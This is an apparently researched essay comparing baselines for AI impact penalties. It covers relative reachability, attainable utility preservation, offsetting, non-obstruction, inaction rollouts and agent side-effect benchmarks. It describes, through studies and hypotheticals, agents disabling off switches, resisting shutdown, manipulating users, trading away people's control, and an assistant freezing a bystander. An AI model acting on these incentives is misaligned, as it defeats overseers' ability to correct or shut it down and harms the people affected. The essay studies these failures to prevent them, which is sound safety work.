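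| Relative reachability, absolute (discounted or not) | put back | left alone |
| Attainable utility, discounted, truncated | sometimes put back | disabled |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | put back | left alone |

Discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability scored 0. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that truncated attainable utility did better only because its learning had not converged.

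The undiscounted, truncated version of relative reachability did not cause offsetting because it gave no penalty for rescuing the vase. Once the vase in the reference world has broken, the agent there can reach only states with a broken vase. The agent that rescued the vase can reach all of those states too, since it can put the vase back. It has therefore lost no options, and the truncated version counts only losses. With discounting, the broken-vase states count as slightly harder to reach, because the agent first has to return the vase and wait for it to break. At a discount factor of 0.99, a delay of three steps lowers a reachability score from 1 to about 0.97, which is enough to cause offsetting. Using an absolute difference causes offsetting even without discounting, because every state with an intact vase counts as a deviation.

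*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) reports the same failure in an agent penalised for absolute changes in attainable utility, measured against never having acted. The agent failed the paper's version of the vase test but passed the other four tests.

### The off switch

In the off-switch test, the reference agent does nothing, so the switch stops it before it reaches its goal and it can reach nothing afterwards. Staying on can only increase what the agent can reach or achieve, and truncation ignores increases, so the agent disabled the switch without penalty. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* gives the same explanation for two penalties that failed its own shutdown test: relative reachability and a version of attainable utility that counts only decreases.

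The result depends on how the environment represents a shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues did not find the same result in another environment, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

Only undiscounted unreachability passed both tests in the table. It failed a third, in which the agent should avoid pushing a box into a corner where it can't be recovered, because the measure treats all irreversible changes alike. So no penalty tested with this baseline behaved well in every environment.

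Some designers still prefer absolute differences. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility and notes that penalising changes in both directions helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. It compares against a single baseline action rather than a whole alternative history, which removes most of the reason for offsetting.

A measure of human power may or may not count a disabled off switch as a loss, depending on how we describe what people can do. If we list "pressing a working off switch" among their abilities, they lack that ability in a world where the AI never existed, so an AI that disables the switch takes nothing from them by comparison. It is safer to list the outcome "this AI is not running", which people have in the reference world and lose when the switch stops working.

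### Taking power back and repaying it elsewhere

Penalizing the absolute difference could give an AI a reason to undo its own successes. Suppose a legal-advice AI earns a reward when tenants win seats on the board that runs their housing. The tenants now have more control than they would have had without the AI, so the AI loses points every month. Once it has the reward, it has a reason to help the landlord get the seats abolished.

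Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that if the AI is given a penalty after it has already had effects, it has a reason to reverse them as far as it can, even if doing so causes harm. A company that added such a penalty five years after launch to make its AI more cautious might prompt the AI to make its largest change yet. They expect late reversals to be the most damaging, because people and other agents may have made decisions that relied on the change. For example, abolishing the tenants' board after it has borrowed money to repair the roof would not return anyone to their original position.

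Truncation removes the AI's reason to take gains back, but if the AI truncates only the total, it can offset losses in one domain with gains in another. For example, a city's traffic AI might be able to reduce congestion faster if residents had no say in transport planning. It could take 6 points of control from the residents' council and give people 6 points of extra choice in shopping and entertainment. The total would remain at its reference level, so the AI would incur no penalty. The AI will tend to compensate people wherever that least hinders its task, which probably rules out giving them more control over the AI itself. Truncating each domain separately would reveal the loss of 6 points, though an AI could still make the same kind of trade within a domain.

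### When people want the AI to undo its effects

Some offsetting just prevents harm from the agent's own earlier actions. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, strangers may walk in, or, in the version that Krakovna and colleagues published, the wind knocks over a vase. In the never-deployed world the door stays shut and the vase intact, so a penalty for departing from that world gives the agent a reason to close the door behind it. A penalty that compares only its latest action with doing nothing gives it no such reason, because once the door is open, doing nothing also leaves it open.

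The post distinguishes effects that are the purpose of the task from effects that only help to complete it. The agent should keep the rescued vase intact but close the door it opened. An impact penalty doesn't separate the two kinds of effect, so the post uses the task reward to do so. If the agent earns a point at every step at which the vase is intact, and not just once for the rescue, it will leave the vase alone as long as the point is worth more than the penalty for that step. Likewise, the legal-advice AI would earn its reward for every month that the tenants kept their seats.

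Lindner and colleagues raised three objections to this repair. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore other damage from finishing the task. Many tasks, such as tutoring a child, have no finished state. And an agent that continues to earn reward after finishing a task has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. The last objection seems the most serious for human power, since truncated penalties already failed to protect the off switch. Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was still unsolved.

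The post's fallback for tasks with occasional rewards is to restart the reference world whenever the agent earns one. The agent then compares the actual world with one in which it rescued the vase and did nothing afterwards. But after a restart, earlier damage no longer counts against the agent. If the traffic AI earned a reward every December, each new reference world would include whatever control it had taken from residents by then.

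Armstrong and Levinstein had already described another way to permit a wanted effect, by assuming it happens in both worlds. In their example, the AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and if the AI is off, a random process picks one. If the stock beats all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The AI then compares the world in which it picked the winner with the world in which the random process did. The owners get rich in both, so their wealth does not count as a deviation. For the tenants, the reference world would be one in which they won their seats without the AI. This removes the AI's reason to abolish the seats and still penalises it for, say, reading the landlord's email. The method works best when people had some real chance of succeeding on their own. Otherwise the reference world is so strange that staying close to it may not be safe.

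### Non-obstruction

The trades between domains are possible because the AI adds gains and losses together. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formalise a stricter standard, *non-obstruction*, which they credit to a 2020 proposal by Turner. The idea is that people should do at least as well with the AI on as with it off, whichever goal they turn out to have:

$$V_g(\text{on}) \ge V_g(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } g \text{ in a stated set } G.$$

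Here $V_g$ is how well people would do if they pursued $g$ with the abilities they really have. The condition counts only losses, and it does so for each goal separately. The AI is not penalized for gains, so it has no reason to reverse them, but a gain on one goal cannot offset a loss on another. If an index of human power rises whenever any goal in $G$ becomes easier to attain, and depends on nothing else, then a non-obstructive AI can never push it below the reference level. An AI that keeps the index above that level may still be obstructive, because the index can rise while some goals become harder to attain.

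Carey and Everitt study an AI that can receive one instruction to shut down. They call a person vigilant if the person requests a shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would be worse, given the information available. They consider all changes in people's goals and behaviour that preserve this vigilance, and prove that an AI is non-obstructive under these changes if and only if it obeys shutdown requests and ensures that the person is vigilant. An AI that obeys but hides bad news from its users would fail. The guarantee does not cover people who stop paying attention when their goals change.

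In Carey and Everitt's model, "off" means that the AI shuts down after it has had a chance to act. They point out that an AI can pass this test by making itself indispensable. The never-deployed baseline prevents this because the AI doesn't exist in the reference world, so it can't make people there depend on it.

Much of the protection depends on $G$. If $G$ contains only the goals people have today, an AI can satisfy all of them and then make the result permanent. For example, an AI could give a town the cheap housing it wants, along with planning rules that nobody can change. By this test, the residents would lose nothing until they wanted something the rules prevent, such as a park. So $G$ has to include goals that people might adopt later.

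The set of goals also has to include goals about who decides. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what it was told. The conversation always ends when it should. But if the user's goal is to be obeyed, the chatbot scores −1, whereas shutting it down would have scored 0. If the set included only goals about results, this chatbot would pass, and so would a benevolent dictator.

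A goal such as "this AI is not running after next year" is also useful, because people can attain it only if the AI lets them turn it off. The goal "nobody ever switches this AI on" must be excluded, because every AI that anyone switches on would fail the test.

Other goals have to be left out of the set because they conflict. The landlord wants the tenants off the board, and two candidates both want to win the same election. An AI that gives voters accurate information will probably hurt one candidate's chances, so including everyone's private ambitions in the set would rule out almost any useful AI. Somebody has to decide which ambitions deserve protection, and the comparison with a world without the AI doesn't determine that.

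Even with a well-chosen set, non-obstruction may be too strict if it allows no losses. Suppose that without an AI, a riverside town could achieve 70% of what it wants from flood protection, or 90% of what it wants from a marina. A survey by the AI would raise the flood protection figure to 95%, but lower the marina figure to 89% by revealing that part of the harbour is unsafe to build on. Strict non-obstruction rules out the survey. A margin of two percentage points would allow it, but twenty AI systems that each used the full margin on the same goal could together lower what people achieve by 40 points.

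## Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment

Under the step-by-step baseline, the reference world splits off from the actual one immediately before each action. Everything the AI did earlier belongs to both worlds, so the comparison shows only what the latest action changes. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced this baseline together with attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. For an action $a$ in state $s$, the penalty is

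$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|.$$

Here $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $Q_i$ is the highest total score the agent could still get on the $i$-th auxiliary reward function. The method divides this penalty by the sum of the $Q_i$ after doing nothing, multiplies it by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the task reward. An action that destroys all the agent's options therefore reduces the reward by exactly $\lambda$. In most of the paper's tests, reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, which removed all the agent's other options, so the net reward was $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never went to the goal. The default $\lambda$ was 0.67.

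The auxiliary functions don't have to be related to what the designers want. Turner and colleagues drew them at random and found that as few as five could be enough to prevent side effects. But the scores are the agent's own, so they can miss what happens to people far away. Turner, in a comment on Krakovna's post about baselines, gave the example of a vase that breaks on the other side of the planet, which would never show up in the agent's scores.

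### Paying for each change once

The step-by-step baseline avoids interference in the sushi restaurant for the same reason as the never-deployed one, but it treats the rescued vase differently. Suppose the penalty for lifting the vase off the belt is 1. The agent receives this penalty once, when it collects its 50 points. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back on the belt would add another penalty of 1. Krakovna and colleagues found that all their penalties performed well in the vase environment with the step-by-step baseline, including those that had scored 0 with the never-deployed baseline.

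Turner and colleagues ran five tests, which involved a crate, a person in the agent's path, an off switch, a rescued vase and a pallet moving towards a person. An agent passed all five if it used the step-by-step baseline, absolute differences and forecasts of later effects. Changing the design made it fail at least one test. For example, an agent that compared the world with the starting state failed the pallet test because it stopped the pallet from reaching the person.

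Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment protects the seats the tenants won on their housing board for the same reason it protects the vase. Once the tenants have the seats, they keep them if the AI does nothing, so helping the landlord abolish the seats would count as a new change. Turner and colleagues describe this baseline as assuming that the world continually readjusts to what the agent does. Whatever people have built on the AI's earlier work, such as the loan for the tenants' roof, becomes part of the reference world.

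But this baseline also never penalizes doing nothing, even when an AI such as the home monitoring system stays silent about a fire. Turner and colleagues see passivity as an advantage when people try to shut an agent down, because an agent that doesn't resist is easier to correct.

### Effects that arrive later

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is falling but intact, so the simplest step-by-step penalty finds little to penalise. By the time the vase hits the ground, the agent is taking a different action, and the penalty misses the breakage because the vase would have broken whatever that action was.

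Designers handle this with inaction rollouts, which forecast what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. They run one forecast from the state after the action and another from the state after doing nothing. When the agent lets go of the vase, it breaks in the first forecast and stays whole in the second, so the agent is penalized for the breakage as soon as it lets go.

Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them over all later steps, giving each state a value of

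$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V(s_{t+k}),$$

where $s_{t+k}$ is the forecast state $k$ steps later and $V$ is something the designers want to preserve, such as a person's ability to attain a goal. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a permanent loss that begins after three steps counts for about 97% of its full size. If each step is a day, a loss of control that begins in a year's time counts for less than 3%.

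Turner and colleagues show why penalizing an agent for disabling its off switch also requires a forecast. Their agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and an auxiliary function gives it a point for every step the agent stays on. At their usual discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points. But if the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second. Disabling it immediately is therefore worth only 1 point more than waiting, so the agent is penalized for a difference of 1 point instead of 250. If the forecast assumes that the agent keeps doing nothing, the forecast ends in shutdown, and the penalty reflects a difference of nearly 250 points.

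Lindner and colleagues object to forecasts that assume the agent never acts again. If an agent jumps, for example, such a forecast assumes it will do nothing to control its landing. An AI that takes over a town's payment system for an hour of repairs would be penalized as if it were going to keep the system. They suggest basing the forecast on another policy, such as the one the agent is actually following.

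The forecast also has to include or exclude people's reactions. In a comment on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, an online discussion of an early step-by-step proposal, one reader warned that an agent has a reason to manipulate people if it isn't penalized for how they react. For example, it would receive no penalty for persuading a mayor to sign away the council's powers. If the forecast includes reactions, though, an AI that publishes accurate figures about a failing council is penalized when voters decide to abolish the council.

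### The red light

Inaction rollouts penalize an agent for a delayed effect when it sets the effect in motion, but give it no reason to prevent the effect afterwards. Krakovna's post illustrates this with an agent driving along a straight road to a destination. On the way there is a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing.

Suppose arriving earns 50 points and the pedestrian's death carries a penalty of 20. Doing nothing harms nobody while the car is parked, but once the agent accelerates, doing nothing means continuing at constant speed through the red light and into the pedestrian. The forecast then includes the collision, so the agent loses 20 points for accelerating.

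At the light, doing nothing leads to the collision, so driving on adds no further penalty and the agent finishes with 30 points. Braking would save the pedestrian but would not restore the 20 points the agent has already lost. With an absolute difference, the agent would lose another 20 points for departing from the default and finish with 10. With a truncated difference, braking would add no penalty, but the agent would arrive later, and even a tiny penalty for the delay would make driving on the better choice. The never-deployed baseline gives the agent a reason to brake, because the pedestrian is alive in the world where the agent was never deployed.

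A larger penalty doesn't help. With a penalty of 60 points, the agent would never set off, even though a careful driver could make the trip without hurting anyone.

The same thing can happen with power. Suppose an AI that manages staffing for a group of hospitals signs a contract to fill gaps in the rota, and the contract moves decisions about shifts from ward staff to a supplier's software in equal stages over twelve months. The forecast shows a loss of 8 points of staff control, and the AI is penalised for all 8 when it signs. After three months, nurses complain that they can no longer swap shifts when a child is ill. The AI could cancel the remaining stages with one message and save 6 of the 8 points, but it has no reason to, because letting the transfer continue matches the baseline of doing nothing and so adds no penalty. If the penalty is the absolute difference from that baseline,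 cancelling would add a further penalty of 6 points.

In comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the agent needs some understanding of what it is affecting, because a dead pedestrian is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, while the deviation measure should give the pedestrian's death more weight. Koen Holtman doubted that adjusting a few weights could capture how people value humans, cats and pigeons, and Krakovna agreed that impact measures probably need some such knowledge. An index of human power already includes some of it, since it has to distinguish people from everything else. But a better index would not protect the nurses' control over their shifts, because the AI incurs the penalty for the loss at signing, however accurately the index measures it.

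Adam Shimi asked whether the agent could compare both options with the present moment, when the pedestrian is still alive. Killing the pedestrian would then count as a bigger change than braking. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give the agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown, because the agent is currently running and able to stay on.

### Fifty small losses

A limit on each action also fails to control the total loss, because the lower level after each action becomes the new point of comparison. Suppose an AI may take any action that lowers the index of human power by at most 1 point. One action might automate the approval of small loans, and another might let software decide which complaints reach a councillor. Fifty actions that each lower the index by 0.9 points would take it from 80 to 35 without breaching the limit.

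If a penalty replaces the limit, all 45 points count against the AI. But it will still take every action whose task reward exceeds its penalty, and nobody has to consider whether the combined loss is acceptable.

Developers could try to repair this with a running total. Let $F(s)$ be the level of human power on some fixed later date if the AI does nothing from state $s$ onward. If we leave chance aside, doing nothing at one step doesn't change this forecast, so the loss from the action at step $t$ is $F(s_{t-1}) - F(s_t)$. When we add up the losses, all the intermediate terms cancel:

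$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(F(s_{t-1}) - F(s_t)\big) = F(s_0) - F(s_T).$$

The term $F(s_0)$ is the power people would have if the AI had done nothing since the start. The running total therefore gives the same result as comparing with the never-deployed baseline, in the version where the AI is installed but idle. In the ten-year example, the separate gains and losses would add up to the 3-point loss that this AI's conduct causes.

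This total would show the 45-point loss, but it also brings back offsetting. If the AI has to keep the total close to zero in both directions, it again has a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. If only a net loss counts, the AI may still undo losses that people chose. Suppose two villages vote to merge their councils and ask the AI to carry out the merger, which counts as a 5-point loss. If the limit is 10 points, the AI could split the councils again to make room for other projects.

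Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result in *All's Well That Ends Well* for a penalty based on distance between states. Naiff and Goel describe the penalty at each step as the change in the agent's distance from the baseline, with discounting, so the total over an episode depends only on where the agent ends up. An agent that makes a mess and cleans it up receives no larger a total penalty than one that never made it, but an agent that rescues the vase can reduce its penalty by letting the vase break afterwards.

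Developers could instead add up the losses without subtracting anything. An AI with a limit of 10 points would then have to stop after eleven of the fifty actions, and it could not make room for more by splitting the councils. But it would also get no credit for cancelling the hospital contract. Krakovna's post identifies this trade-off as a fundamental problem with the step-by-step baseline, because removing the reason to put the vase back also removes the reason to brake at the light.

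### Restarting the comparison after a reward

The post concludes that a baseline should penalise delayed effects, create no reason to interfere, and be computable from the present state without the agent's history. It relies on the task reward to protect wanted effects. The step-by-step baseline meets the last two requirements but only partly meets the first, as the red light example shows.

The never-deployed baseline can't be computed from the present state alone, because designers need to know how long the agent has been running to find the matching moment in the reference world. Krakovna suggests comparing the agent's policy with doing nothing just once, at the start, by running both for the same random number of steps and comparing where they end up. This requires a complete model of the environment, and nobody has one for a society.

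Krakovna's hybrid baseline restarts the reference world whenever the agent earns a reward, which handles both the red light and vase examples. The driving agent earns its reward only on arrival, so until then the baseline is still a world where the car stayed parked, and the agent has a reason to brake.

The hybrid also needs an inaction rollout at every restart. Otherwise the agent could begin a harmful process just before collecting its reward, and the process would then continue in both worlds without penalty. With the rollout, the agent incurs a penalty for the process but has no reason to stop the process after the restart. If the staffing AI earned its reward for signing the contract, the nurses would be no better off than before.

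The hybrid works like the never-deployed baseline if the only reward comes at the end, and like the step-by-step baseline if every action is rewarded. Suppose the limit in the accumulation example is a loss of 1 point between one reward and the next. If a reward comes after every ten actions, the loss between rewards is 9 points, which breaches the limit. If a reward comes after every action, there are fifty separate losses of 0.9 points, as before, and none breaches it. An assistant rewarded for each message it answers would be close to this second case.

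Naiff and Goel instead consider a fixed window, in which the AI chooses a plan for a certain number of steps and compares it with doing nothing for that long. Within the window, the AI has a reason to close the front door it opened on the way to the store, but not to reverse old changes that people have since relied on. Effects that arrive after the window still go unpenalised, so a one-month window would cover very little of the twelve-month hospital transfer.

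Lindner and colleagues, who objected to relying on the task reward, suggest using a causal graph of the task to separate wanted from unwanted offsetting. The agent would have to leave alone whatever completing the task causes, such as the vase being intact, but could undo its other effects, such as the open door. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a distinct goal. Even with a clear goal, the agent might have to leave harmful effects in place. If the hospital AI's task is to fill the rota by signing the contract, completing it also causes the nurses' loss of control.

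Penalties defined by the agent's own options have a further weakness, since an agent can weaken them by delegating or by limiting itself.

### Tests on language-model agents

Later researchers kept the step-by-step baseline and tried it in larger simulations. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. A single random auxiliary function was enough for the agent to complete its task and avoid many side effects. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the same baseline for the original reasons, which are that the agent isn't penalized repeatedly for one action and isn't penalized for doing nothing.

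Researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished systems, as Kovalenko and Redchych observe in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), for example, tests whether coding agents that complete a harmless task also delete unrelated files or weaken access controls.

These tests can compare the agent's changes with those its user authorised, instead of with doing nothing, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does. If the user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, cancelling the whole series counts as damage. The researchers gave 201 office tasks to 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these failures involved ambiguous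 requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On the unambiguous tasks, agents made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of successful runs.

Checking an agent's changes against a list of authorised ones doesn't require forecasting a reference world, but, like the step-by-step baseline, it gives the agent no credit for repairing damage it has done. An agent that cancelled the whole series and then restored it would have made two unauthorised changes. Authorisation also doesn't show whether people lose power, because a manager can authorise an AI to take decisions away from the rest of the team.

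In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) train a model with penalties for individual bad actions, such as destructive commands, and a reward for the outcome. Fixed rules identify the bad actions. On a set of command-line tasks, their small model committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 when trained on outcomes alone. It rarely solved the tasks under either method, but it took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so it had not simply become passive. When Li and Shi used a penalty without an outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every training run.

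The method also gives an agent credit for meeting an obligation, such as completing a required check. A similar rule could reward an AI for cancelling a harmful transfer it had started, which the step-by-step baseline doesn't do, but someone would have to think of the rule beforehand.

Kovalenko and Redchych label software tools by their effects and require an agent to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action. Training small models to avoid verified mistakes added nothing to what they learned from good examples. Asking for confirmation also carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools, which is a reason to doubt that an AI trained to avoid particular losses of control would recognise new ones.

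*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* stays closer to attainable utility preservation. Weaker models score each action a stronger model might take, and the penalty is the total difference between these scores and those for a cautious default action. The weight of the penalty rises after a violation and falls after safe actions, until the long-run violation rate meets a chosen target. In a text-based adventure game with moral choices, adding the penalty with a 10% target lowered the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9% and the average game score from 54 to 49.

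According to the paper, controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. It also may not prevent losses from accumulating, since a steady rate of small losses can continue indefinitely. The game has no action that amounts to doing nothing, so the researchers used the available action with the fewest ethical violations as the default. They therefore had to judge what was harmful before they could define the baseline.

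## Deciding what counts as doing nothing

Any baseline defined by what would have happened if the AI had done nothing needs an inaction policy, a rule for what the AI does while it counts as doing nothing. The rule is easy to write for a small simulation. Krakovna and colleagues give their agents an action that has the same effect as being switched off for one step. For an AI that produces text, Naiff and Goel mention outputting an empty string. In most real settings, there are several possible rules, and they lead to different verdicts.

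In a hypothetical case, a town council uses an AI to handle residents' requests to speak at public hearings. In one month, 100 residents apply and 65 get to speak.

| What counts as doing nothing | What would have happened | Residents who would have spoken | Verdict on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output | Requests pile up and nobody notices | 0 | gain of 65 |
| Random action | The AI approves each request on a coin toss | 50 | gain of 15 |
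| Refusal | The AI turns residents away and many phone the clerk | 60 | gain of 5 |
| Shutdown | The clerk sees that the system is off and takes over | 70 | loss of 5 |
| Safe routine | The AI forwards every request to the clerk | 85 | loss of 20 |
| What people expect | The AI approves everyone who meets the published rules | 90 | loss of 25 |

Producing no output differs from shutdown only in whether the clerk notices that the AI has stopped. A gridworld has no clerk, so Krakovna and colleagues can treat the two as the same. A refusal is an output, and its effect depends on the wording. Residents will probably call the clerk if the refusal includes the clerk's phone number, but they may give up if it doesn't.

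An auditor can report several of these figures. The council can use the comparison with shutdown to judge whether residents would be better off without the AI, and the comparison with expected conduct to judge whether the AI did its job. Developers who train the AI on a penalty have to choose one reference. If the reference is no output and the penalty is truncated, the AI could cut the number of speakers from 65 to 1 without being penalized. If the reference is people's expectations, the AI is penalized for any number below 90, but it could reduce the penalty by convincing residents that most requests fail.

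### The winding road

Naiff and Goel, drawing on earlier research, describe a self-driving car about to enter a curve. If doing nothing means holding the wheel still, the car crashes. The same is true at every bend on a winding road, so the reference world always contains a crash.

Say the people on the road would lose 100 points in all from the crash. The car could take the bend properly, and they would lose nothing, or it could cut the corner and force a cyclist into a ditch, and they would lose 20. If the penalty is a truncated difference between the totals, both options score zero because both are better than the crash, so the car will cut the corner if that saves a second. An absolute difference is worse, because it penalizes the car for improving on the reference. The penalty is 100 points for taking the bend properly, 80 for cutting the corner and zero for a full crash, so the car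 has a reason to force the cyclist off the road rather than take the bend properly.

Counting each person's losses separately protects the cyclist only if the crash would have missed him. Inaction rollouts don't help much either. After a clean turn, the car in the forecast does nothing and leaves the road at the next bend. The forecasts with and without the turn therefore both end in a wreck, a few seconds apart, and the comparison leaves out any harm that would have appeared later.

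A safe routine, such as slowing down and pulling over, is a more sensible baseline. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* describes one for self-driving cars in Britain. The car gives its driver ten seconds to take control, and if the driver doesn't react, it flashes its emergency lights, slows down and stops. In the paper's example, a car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, which is too soon for the routine. The car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, who would have been hurt much more badly if the car had done nothing. Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved round the obstacle and escaped unhurt.

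The paper scores the collision at 0, the fence at 0.5 and an escape at 1. Hitting the fence is then 0.5 better than doing nothing and 0.5 worse than alerting Bob. The manufacturer can remove the second comparison by building a car that can only do nothing or hit the fence. Whoever lists an AI's options can influence the verdict in the same way.

### A reference assistant that acts at random

Yang and colleagues, in their study of users and bystanders, chose random action as the reference. In symbols, the empowerment they measure is

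$$E(s) = I(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $A$ is the person's next $H$ actions, and $S_H$ is the state the person reaches by taking those actions from state $s$. If four courses of action lead to four different squares and the person is equally likely to choose each, empowerment is 2 bits. If all four lead to the same square, empowerment is 0.

Other researchers often define empowerment as the highest mutual information a person could achieve by any way of choosing actions. Yang and colleagues' definition uses the person's actual way of choosing, so a man who always takes the same route would have 0 bits of empowerment even if he could take others. Their estimate avoids this problem by trying each possible first move equally often. It then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random for the remaining steps. The trained assistant therefore affects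 the estimate only through the situations it has already created.

The researchers generated 400 layouts of walls, boxes and goals on a 5-by-5 grid, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability, and set $H$ to 3. The simulated user and bystander each took the shortest path to a goal, and a new goal appeared when they reached it. One kind of assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment. The other inferred the user's goal and learned to help them reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that chose its actions uniformly at random.

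| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a statistically significant difference only for the two assistants that could move boxes from anywhere. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that makes the user's goal harder to reach, and freezes the bystander to remove it. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it has already allowed for the noise and has less reason to freeze the bystander.

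Giving the assistant more abilities did not always increase disempowerment. When the empowerment-maximising assistant could move any box, instead of only those beside it, the rate fell from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to get in the bystander's way. The reference may also explain part of the pattern, because a random assistant that can freeze people presumably freezes the bystander sometimes, which makes it an easier standard to beat. The layout generator also starts the user in a spot where boxes can trap them, so the rates apply to cramped rooms, not to shared spaces in general.

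In a separate test on 110 layouts, the researchers trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original empowerment-maximising assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. This objective needs no reference assistant during training, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give the bystander. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and note that there is no correct answer to the question of whom the assistant should favour.

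### The bystander in the corner

In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner with a box in the way. The assistant could move the box from anywhere, but the user's goal never appears in that corner, so the assistant learns to leave the box alone. Yang and colleagues describe this as disempowerment by omission.

Whether leaving a bystander trapped counts as disempowerment depends on the reference. Suppose a box traps the bystander, who has 0 bits of empowerment while trapped and 2 bits once free. An idle assistant leaves the bystander with 0 bits. A random one moves the box half the time, which gives an average of 1 bit. An assistant that leaves the bystander trapped therefore disempowers them by 0 bits relative to the idle assistant, 1 bit relative to the random one, and 2 bits relative to a routine that frees anyone who is stuck.

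The random reference also depends on details that should be irrelevant. If the designers gave the assistant enough extra pointless actions, a random assistant might free the bystander only one time in ten, and the same failure to help would then count as a loss of 0.2 bits. Where most actions are dangerous, a random reference sets too low a standard, as the crash on the winding road did. An insulin pump that gave random doses would probably kill its user, so almost any other pump would count as empowering.

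### When inaction is never a fault

If an AI is never at fault for inaction, it can let people lose power to any cause other than its own actions. Suppose an AI that answers voters' questions for an election office notices that another program has wrongly deleted 3,000 people from the register. One message to the staff would restore them. If inaction means no output, these people also lose their votes in the reference world, so the AI isn't penalized for staying silent. A truncated penalty doesn't penalize it for warning the staff either, but the AI will stay silent if sending the message takes even a little time from its task. An absolute penalty gives the AI a reason to stay silent, because it would be penalized for saving 3,000 votes, which counts as a large change.

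Gradual disempowerment could continue even if every AI system passed its own test, because no system would have to prevent a loss it did not start.

Treating all inaction as a fault would probably be worse. An AI that had to prevent every loss it could would obstruct people's own choices, such as the referendum in the ten-year example. It would also have a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't prevent losses once it is off.

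A narrower rule holds the AI responsible only for what its role requires. Richens and colleagues can express this rule through their choice of default action. If guidelines require a doctor to give a treatment, the default is to give it, so withholding it can count as harm, whereas a passer-by with no duty of care has a default of giving no treatment and only fails to help. By this reasoning, a home monitoring system is at fault if it ignores smoke. The AI at the election office is a harder case, because nobody asked it to check the register.

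### The Paralysis Argument

A moral rule that favours inaction can forbid almost every action. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) raise this objection to common non-consequentialist views, on which the rightness of an act depends on more than how good its results are. Many people with such views think that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm, and stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit.

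The argument starts from the unforeseeable effects of everyday actions. Someone who drives to the supermarket for milk slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which person is born. Everything that person later does is partly a result of the drive. Some of the people born because of it will cause fatal accidents, while other fatal accidents will never happen because the drivers who would have caused them were never born. Over a long enough future, MacAskill and Mogensen expect the drive to cause hundreds or thousands of fatal accidents, perhaps millions, and to prevent numbers in the same range.

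They compare the drive to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. The person who rolls gets a dollar whatever the total, but a low total saves a life and a high total kills someone. They argue that nobody should roll on standard non-consequentialist views.

For example, suppose each death a person causes counts as −2, each death they merely allow counts as −1, and each life saved counts as +1, whether they bring about the rescue or allow it. Suppose also that 100 people will die and 100 will be saved in unforeseeable ways whether the person drives or stays at home. Driving scores −200 + 100 = −100, and staying at home scores −100 + 100 = 0. More rescues would raise both scores equally, and the milk is worth far too little to make up the difference. It seems to follow that people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen find this absurd and present it as a problem for anyone who accepts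 both asymmetries.

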